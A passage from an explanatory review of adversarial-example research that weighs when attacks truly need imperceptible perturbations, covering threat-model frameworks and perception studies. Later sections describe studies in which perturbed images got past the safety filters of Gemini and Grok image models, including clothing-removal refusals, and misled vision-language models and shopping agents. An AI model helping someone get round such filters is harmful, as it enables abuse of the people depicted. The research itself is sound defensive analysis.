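| Projected gradient descent within an LPIPS distance | 9% | 1.5% | 22.0% | 29.2% |
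| Stronger search within the same LPIPS distance | 27% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 2.4% |

People noticed the L∞ and L2 noise about equally often, but the network trained on L∞ noise classified 55.7% of images correctly under L∞ noise and only 3.7% under L2 noise. Gilmer and colleagues are right here, because the network had learned to resist a particular shape of perturbation rather than faint changes in general. The other two networks did better against attacks they had not seen in training, so how badly robustness fails to carry over depends on the shape of the ball. None of the networks withstood the stronger of the two attacks that search within an LPIPS distance.

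Carlini and colleagues are also right, within limits. If an attacker may make any class-preserving change to a digital photograph, a model that fails on such a change inside the ball also fails against that attacker. The argument requires that the attacker can produce the perturbation, and someone editing a malicious program can't change its features freely, because the program must still work. The argument also requires that the perturbation preserve the class, so it is strong at 1/255 on photographs and weak at 0.4 on MNIST.

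The two sides therefore disagree less about the facts than about how much a rising score matters. Goodfellow suggests choosing between models by estimating how often attackers will be present. If a robust model loses *a* points of accuracy on clean inputs and gains *r* points under attack, it is the better choice when the share of attacked inputs exceeds *a*/(*a* + *r*). In one ImageNet comparison he discusses, the break-even share was 7.1%.

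The formula's result depends heavily on the kind of attack. By Laidlaw and colleagues' figures, a network trained on L∞ noise was 7.4 points less accurate on clean images than an ordinary network, which got no images right under either L∞ noise or pixel shifts. The robust network is worth using once attackers supply 12% of the inputs if they use L∞ noise, or 62% if they shift pixels.

### What a paper should report

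A paper should state which condition it claims. It should specify the observer, the viewing time and whether the original was available if it calls a perturbation imperceptible, and an oracle and a list of allowed answers if it calls the perturbation label-preserving. When an experiment only requires the true class to stay the same, researchers can drop the word "imperceptible" and don't have to test whether people can see the change.

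Invisibility, inconspicuousness and label preservation each need their own test. A test of invisibility needs identical pairs of images, and a test of inconspicuousness needs clean images shown alone. Computed scores can help rank attacks, and Dai and colleagues sensibly report scores that use the original image separately from scores that don't. To test label preservation, researchers need people to label a sample of the attack's successes, with "can't tell" as an allowed answer. They need a fresh sample for each network, since attacks on more robust networks change the true class more often.

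Robust accuracy would be easier to interpret if researchers split it into three numbers. Bartoldson and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 allow this. Their network correctly classified 73.7% of test images under attack. It misclassified another 19.0% that raters accepted as valid. The raters rejected the remaining 7.3%, so those images don't show whether the network can withstand a class-preserving attack. A single score of 73.7% combines the last two groups.

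Reporting one budget also doesn't show where each condition stops holding. Göpfert (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, proposes plotting robustness at every perturbation size, and Borji suggests drawing the same kind of curve for people. Researchers could mark on such a curve the size at which observers begin to notice the change and the size at which labellers begin to change their answers. For broad classes such as "dog" and "truck", observers will usually notice first, and a model should still withstand the visible perturbations between the two sizes. For two similar species of woodpecker, the order could be reversed, because an expert may relabel a bird after an edit that a casual observer misses.

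Papers that claim a security benefit need more than this. Gilmer and colleagues ask researchers to base the attacker's limits on at least one named real system and to justify any loss of accuracy on clean inputs. They also suggest keeping some families of class-preserving changes out of training and testing the finished model on them. People still have to confirm that those changes preserve the class, but they can check a fixed family once, before testing any model. A search inside a norm ball produces new images for every model it attacks, so people would have to check those images each time.

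## Which condition real attacks have to meet

An attacker only has to hide a change from people who would otherwise stop the attack. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues sorted realistic attacks by the limits on the attacker and found no compelling case that required an invisible change. Researchers have since proposed several attacks that seem to require one. Others have studied how criminals get past machine-learning systems in practice.

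### Five sets of rules

Gilmer and colleagues distinguish five sets of rules for what an attacker may submit to a model:

- Indistinguishable perturbation: the attacker receives an input drawn at random from the data and may only change it in ways that no person can detect.
- Content-preserving perturbation: the attacker also receives an input, but may change it in any way that keeps its content. A picture of a particular person must still clearly show that person.
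- Non-suspicious input: the attacker may submit anything that a person would take for a real input.
- Content-constrained input: the attacker may submit anything that carries a certain content, such as any picture of a cat. For a malicious program, the content is what the program does.
- Unconstrained input: the attacker may submit anything at all.

Most of these rules match conditions already defined. An indistinguishable perturbation is imperceptible to someone who has the original, and a non-suspicious input is inconspicuous. Content preservation is close to label preservation but can be stricter, because replacing one face with another keeps the class "person" while changing the content. Under the content-constrained rules, the attacker has no original label to preserve, as in Brown and colleagues' contest with birds and bicycles.

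An invisible change to an ordinary photograph usually satisfies the other four sets of rules too, so a defence that stops only invisible changes covers the smallest set of attacks. Non-suspicious and content-constrained inputs overlap only in part. A spam e-mail meets the content constraint because it carries its advertisement, but it may look suspicious. A stranger's holiday photograph looks real but fails the spammer's content constraint because it contains no advertisement.

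### Four questions

These rules differ in what people have to think of the input and in whether the attacker starts from a fixed one. Four questions are enough to place a scenario:

1. Who sees the input, and would they stop the attack?
2. Does that person have the original?
3. What has to survive the change?
4. Does the attacker choose the starting point?

An adversarial input has to be inconspicuous only if someone who would object to it will see it. Even then, a difference from the original matters only if that person can compare the two. Among Liu and colleagues' observers, only those who had the original could make that comparison; the others had samples or nothing.

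The content an attack must preserve doesn't depend on whether anyone objects. For example, readers may recognise spam at once, but the spammer still needs them to be able to read the advertisement. The choice of starting point matters because an attacker who can use any photograph can pick one in which the change doesn't show.

### Applying the questions

Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past software that compares the stream with the copyrighted broadcast. Viewers can see odd cropping or a wide border, but they put up with it because they want the stream to work. Gilmer and colleagues note that pirates already make such obvious changes. The stream still has to show the same match and stay watchable, so the change has to preserve the content, but it can be as visible as viewers will tolerate.

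A spammer has more freedom, because any message that carries the advertisement will do. Some spammers put their text into images they make from scratch, so no original exists. Malware authors have even more freedom over how a program looks, because usually nobody reads it before it runs. It only has to keep its harmful function. Some defence papers assume that the attacker makes a small change to a randomly chosen malicious program, but Gilmer and colleagues find it implausible that malware authors would limit themselves this way.

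Road signs are the most common motivating example. An attacker who wants self-driving cars to crash at a junction needs the stop sign to stay readable only if human drivers should still stop as usual. Otherwise the attacker can knock the sign over, which Gilmer and colleagues point out takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time. Strictly, this isn't an adversarial example, because a network that finds no sign makes no mistake. Wind also blows signs over, so the cars have to cope with missing ones.

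The condition that an attack on face recognition has to meet depends on whether guards are present. Suppose that cameras at an entrance look for people on a list of banned visitors. If guards watch too, a banned visitor needs a disguise that passes for an ordinary, uncovered face. The guards don't know the banned people, so they have no original face to compare the disguise with, and a banned group can send whichever member is easiest to disguise. Without guards, the disguise only has to fool the camera.

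The requirement is stricter if the system admits only people on a list and a guard compares each visitor with the photograph on file. Gilmer and colleagues expect an intruder to prefer a disguise that fools the guard as well as the system. People would give the disguised face a different name, so the disguise preserves the label if the oracle is the visitor's real identity, but not if it is the guard's judgement.

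A voice assistant might obey a command hidden in a television advertisement. The sound has to seem harmless only if someone is listening and the assistant acts without replying aloud, since a spoken confirmation would give the attack away anyway. Gilmer and colleagues ask how much less suspicious a nearly unchanged recording would be than a short burst of unintelligible noise. Qin and colleagues found that listeners reported noise in altered recordings barely more often than in clean ones, but they didn't ask the listeners to judge a burst of noise for comparison.

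A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone by face recognition needs a fake face that exists as a physical object. It doesn't have to look convincing to anyone, because the thief is alone with the phone.

Gilmer and colleagues treat poisoned training data as a separate problem, but the same questions apply. Suppose a dataset's owner reviews pictures contributed by strangers. Without the originals, the owner can only check whether each picture looks normal and fits its label. The attacker can choose which pictures to send, but they must look normal and belong to the class on their label.

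If the attacker instead tampers with pictures the owner already holds, the owner may have a backup. A program can then compare the two copies and find every altered pixel, visible or not. In that case, invisibility helps the attacker only if the owner compares the pictures by eye.

| Scenario | Who sees the input | Has the original? | What has to survive | Attacker chooses the start? | Condition to meet |
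|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pirated stream | Viewers, who want it to work | No | The match | No | Content preserved |
| Spam | Recipients | No | The advertisement | Yes | Content present |
| Malware | Usually nobody | No | The harmful function | Yes | Function present |
| Road sign, to cause any crash | Drivers and pedestrians | No | Nothing | Partly | None, though subtlety helps |
| Road sign, to fool only machines | Drivers and pedestrians | No | The sign's meaning | Partly | Label preserved |
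| Face recognition with guards, banned visitors | Guards | No | An ordinary-looking face | Yes | Inconspicuous |
| Face recognition without guards | Nobody who would object | No | Nothing | Yes | None |
| Voice assistant, resident listening | The resident | No | Nothing | Yes | Inconspicuous |
| Voice assistant, nobody listening | Nobody | No | Nothing | Yes | None |
| Stolen phone | The thief | No | Nothing | Yes | None |
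| Poisoned data from strangers | The dataset's owner | No | The match between picture and label | Yes | Inconspicuous, label correct |
| Poisoned data in the owner's collection | The dataset's owner | Possibly | The match between picture and label | No | Invisible only if the owner compares by eye |

"None" means only that people place no limit on the input. The input still has to make the system do what the attacker wants.

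### Whether any attacker needs an invisible change

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product, service or system that an attacker could only exploit with an indistinguishable change, and found no compelling example. They concede that subtlety often helps the attacker, who can deny the attack more easily and may be able to use it for longer. But an attacker who can't make a change invisible may still succeed with a visible one or by starting from a different input. *An Adversarial Adversarial Paper Review Review* (2018), a blog post by Modern Descartes on their paper, claims more bluntly that imperceptibility enables no attack.

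A real attack would need to be imperceptible only if someone who could stop it compared the altered input with the original by eye and objected to any difference, however harmless. The attacker would also have to be unable to use a different input. These circumstances rarely occur together, because a person who has the original can often use it instead or compare the two with software.

Among the examples in the defence literature, an altered number plate comes fairly close to requiring an imperceptible change. A driver wants traffic cameras to misread the plate, but a police officer who stops the car should see nothing wrong. The driver can't choose another plate, and the officer may be able to look up the registration. But the officer compares letters and numbers rather than pixels, and a dirty plate can pass. Gilmer and colleagues add that people may review the camera's photographs, so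 a plate that fools only software would gain the driver little.

Subtle perturbations can still help an attacker a great deal by delaying the first report of an image. If each viewer independently reports the image with probability p, the first report comes after 1/p viewings on average. Annotators in *The Alignment Illusion* flagged 0.83% of perturbed pictures, and at that rate the first report would come after about 120 viewings. Zhao and colleagues' participants flagged 27.4%, which would reduce the average to fewer than four. Both studies used perturbations of up to 8/255, so the delay probably depends heavily on whether viewers are looking for tampering.

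### Images that strangers pass on

Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, describe an attack in which the changes to an image seem to have to be imperceptible. Many AI services run a separate guard model that checks each request and blocks those it classes as unsafe. The attacker alters harmless pictures, such as landscapes and pets, so that the guard model classes them as violent or sexual, then posts them on public websites. When people download the pictures and use them in ordinary requests, the service refuses. In tests with simulated users, the attack succeeded 78% to 84% of the time across four guard models. The researchers had full access to these models but didn't know what text would accompany the pictures.

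Shi and colleagues require the attacker's changes to be imperceptible, so that users don't detect the tampering and the images keep circulating. They express this as a limit on the L∞ norm and say the altered picture must be indistinguishable from the original.

Their reason only supports a weaker constraint, that the picture look normal, because someone who downloads a landscape has never seen the unaltered version. The attacker also chooses the picture, and could start with one that already looks grainy. Invisibility would matter more for a picture that people know well, but most of them would compare it with their memory of the original.

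The picture has to stay harmless, because a guard model is right to block a violent one. The attack must therefore be label-preserving. It must also be inconspicuous, because it depends more than most attacks on lasting a long time. A single refusal does little damage, so the attacker wants many people to see many false alarms until they stop trusting the filter. Gilmer and colleagues concede that subtlety can help an attack last longer, and that advantage matters here.

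### Images aimed at an AI system while a user watches

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct challenge to the 2018 finding. Zhang and colleagues study people who ask a vision-language model about a picture and trust the answer. An attacker alters the picture so that the model responds as if it showed something else. They accept that many earlier attacks didn't need to be imperceptible, but argue that here imperceptibility itself enables the harm, because the user has no sign that the model is responding to a different image.

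In one experiment, researchers altered eight photographs of well-documented events, including the Apollo 11 moon landing, and asked each of six models five times whether each photograph was authentic. Claude Opus 4.6 called the events fake in 37.5% of its answers, GPT 5.4 in 67.5% and Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview in 100%.

A user who reads a model's answer about an altered photograph usually has no original to compare it with. Anyone can look up a famous photograph, but copies of it differ in size, colour and compression, so a slight difference between two copies is not suspicious. An altered photograph of the moon landing, for example, has to show the landing and look like an ordinary copy. A colour filter that had the same effect on the model would work just as well for the attacker.

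Zhang and colleagues' attacks support this weaker reading. They used a budget of 8/255 for most pictures but raised it to 32/255 for photographs of medicine packages, because the models read the printed text well. That is twice the budget at which Zhao and colleagues' participants could tell perturbed images from clean ones fairly well. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks are "not fully imperceptible" and that attentive users could detect some of them. They reply that an attacker may need to fool only some users. This is a good reason to consider the attack dangerous, but it does little to show that the perturbation must be invisible.

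The model's answer can also give the attack away to a user who is watching, if it doesn't fit the picture. In one test, Zhang and colleagues altered a picture of worn-out, brandless shoes so that Grok, xAI's chatbot, would recommend them. Grok did, but called them Air Jordans. In another, they replaced a product picture in a page of Amazon search results with an altered picture of a toy watch made of sweets. ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with a built-in AI agent, recommended it as "more premium" than its competitors. Anyone who looked at that product would see sweets, however well the attacker had hidden the noise.

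If an agent buys things unattended, nobody may look at a product's picture until something goes wrong. Zhang and colleagues take the observer to be an auditor who inspects the picture later, and require that the seller can plausibly deny having tampered with it. Because the seller supplied the picture, the auditor is unlikely to have an earlier version to compare it with. The picture has to look like a routine product photograph to the auditor.

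An attacker who wants to get forbidden material past a safety filter needs people to recognise the material, so the altered picture must keep its content but may look suspicious. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a Gemini image model that refuses to edit photographs of public figures. It refused every unaltered photograph but accepted 86 of 100 altered ones. From a sample of the results, the researchers estimate that most show the right person perfectly. In the others, some facial features had changed and the picture only resembled the person, so those attacks got past the filter but lost some of the content.

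### Pictures that people alter to protect them

Artists and photographers can alter their own pictures before publishing them, for example to stop image generators from copying their style or people from making deepfakes of a face. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...* (Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) calls these changes protective perturbations and describes them as typically imperceptible.

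An artist protecting a picture comes closest to needing an invisible perturbation. The artist sees the altered picture, has the original and can't substitute another work. A portrait with a faint grey pattern over it still shows the same sitter, but the artist may not want to publish it. The side-by-side test is the right one for this observer. In the protection study described earlier, volunteers who compared the two versions side by side found the protected copy in most pairs, even at 8/255.

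Invisibility is still a preference here, because the artist can publish a visibly altered picture. Some artists might accept faint grain for better protection. Visitors to the artist's website don't have the original to compare it with, so the change only has to be inconspicuous to them.

Invisible protection may also be easier to remove. Pleimling and colleagues tested six protection schemes in eight case studies and found that general-purpose image generators could remove the protection without being adjusted to the particular scheme. They suggest one reason is that most of these generators compress a picture into a smaller representation that keeps mainly what matters to human perception, then rebuild the picture from it. Changes that people barely perceive may be lost in this process.

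A person who copies a picture needs only the style or the face to survive, and doesn't care whether the copy matches the original exactly. The artist has one chance to protect the picture, because they can't add new protection to copies that others have already taken. Pleimling and colleagues recommend research into smoother changes spread over larger areas of a picture, though one scheme that worked this way failed when they cropped the image by 0.7%.

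Attackers face a similar tension between hiding a change and keeping its effect. In *How stealthy is stealthy?*, Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) argue that an attack on an online classifier has to survive image compression and evade both automatic detection and human inspection. They compared their own attack, ECLIPSE, with three published ones. All four change a picture of a cat step by step until the classifier labels it "dog".

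For human inspection, 127 people saw single images, some clean, and rated how altered each looked from 0 ("not altered") to 3 ("very much visible"). The table shows how often they gave a 0 or 1. It also shows how many altered images kept almost all of their effect under JPEG compression, and how well software could separate altered images from clean ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

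| Attack | Rated 0 or 1 by people | Unharmed by compression | Detection by software |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA-DCT | 82.3% | 1.3% | 0.73 |
| ECLIPSE | 62.6% | 18.7% | 0.50 |
| SimBA | 27.2% | 2.0% | 0.63 |
| Square Attack | 8.9% | 15.3% | 0.96 |

The attack that people noticed least, SimBA-DCT, was also the most fragile. This isn't surprising, because JPEG compression discards detail that people hardly see. But SimBA was both easy to notice and fragile, and four attacks are too few to establish a general rule.

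Panebianco and colleagues conclude that ECLIPSE strikes the best balance, but they didn't measure all three properties on the same images. The survey used a budget of 0.05, about 13/255, while the tests of compression and software detection used 0.1, so the perturbations in those tests were probably easier to see. Also, a rating of 1 means "slightly visible", so some of the people counted in the 62.6% had noticed something.

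Participants had no original to compare each image against, so the survey measured inconspicuousness. Those who had never heard of adversarial examples gave higher ratings to every kind of image, including unaltered ones, as one would expect if they were readier to suspect tampering. Whether an attacker needs a good score depends on the scenario. It would matter to someone posting pictures for strangers to share, but not to a thief with a stolen phone.

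### What attackers have done

The best-documented altered images in criminal use are pornographic pictures that advertise illicit products and services, and people can easily see the changes. Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Stealthy Porn*, collected about four million images from two Chinese platforms, Baidu Tieba and Sina Weibo, and found over 4,000 such advertisements that had escaped at least one of four automatic filters. The advertisers had added noise, blurred parts of the pictures or removed the colour.

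The advertisers had to preserve enough of the sexual content to attract customers, and a link, account name or code that customers could use to contact them. Yuan and colleagues designed their detector to exploit these requirements. It looks for text or codes, then finds the people in the picture and examines each one separately, because an advertiser who obscured everything would lose customers. Of the images it flagged, 91% were advertisements of this kind, and it found 85% of those present.

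Of the advertisements the researchers found, 35.6% had escaped all four filters. The researchers counted only pictures that had already escaped at least one filter, so this isn't the success rate for altering an image. Their search would also have missed any picture that fooled their own detector, so it can't rule out subtler attacks.

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that attackers generally rely on simple tactics. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. They also examined phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022, a security company's detector was uncertain about some 9,000 of these pages. Most were unlike anything in the detector's training data, and in a small sample of the rest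 the researchers found tricks that have been known for decades.

This is good evidence about common attacks and weaker evidence about rare ones. A carefully optimised page might make the detector confident that it was harmless, so it wouldn't appear among the pages the detector was uncertain about. Similarly, an attack that nobody notices won't appear in a database of incidents. Apruzzese and colleagues' answer to whether real attackers compute gradients is "We cannot prove it (yet)."

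Their argument about effort is stronger. They expect attackers to choose the easiest method that works, and using expertise in the subject can be easier than optimisation. In a 2021 contest, entrants had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The first- and third-placed teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing.

A phishing page has to look right to victims who may remember the real site but don't have it open for comparison. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 470 people, using pages the researchers had altered to fool a detector and real phishing pages that had got past a commercial one. Most of the altered pages deceived people about as well as ordinary phishing pages did. People who said they visited a brand's website more often were worse at spotting phishing, which the researchers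 attribute to overconfidence, so remembering the original is apparently much less useful than having it to hand.

More recent work doesn't change this picture much. For software that looks for intruders in network traffic, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real-world cases and has a separate category for those in which academics attacked a real or realistic system without malice. The 2026 demonstrations by Zhang and colleagues belong in that category too.

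In late 2025, people generated millions of sexual deepfakes, mostly of women, by prompting Grok. X, the social network where Grok runs, then tightened its moderation of edits to pictures of women. Zhang and colleagues later tested a Grok image model with pictures of computer-generated women. It refused every clothing-removal request when the picture was unaltered, but accepted 81% when they had perturbed the picture. Once a filter blocks plain requests, abusers gain a reason to alter images. The altered picture still has to show the intended woman, but the abuser doesn't need to hide the alteration from anyone.
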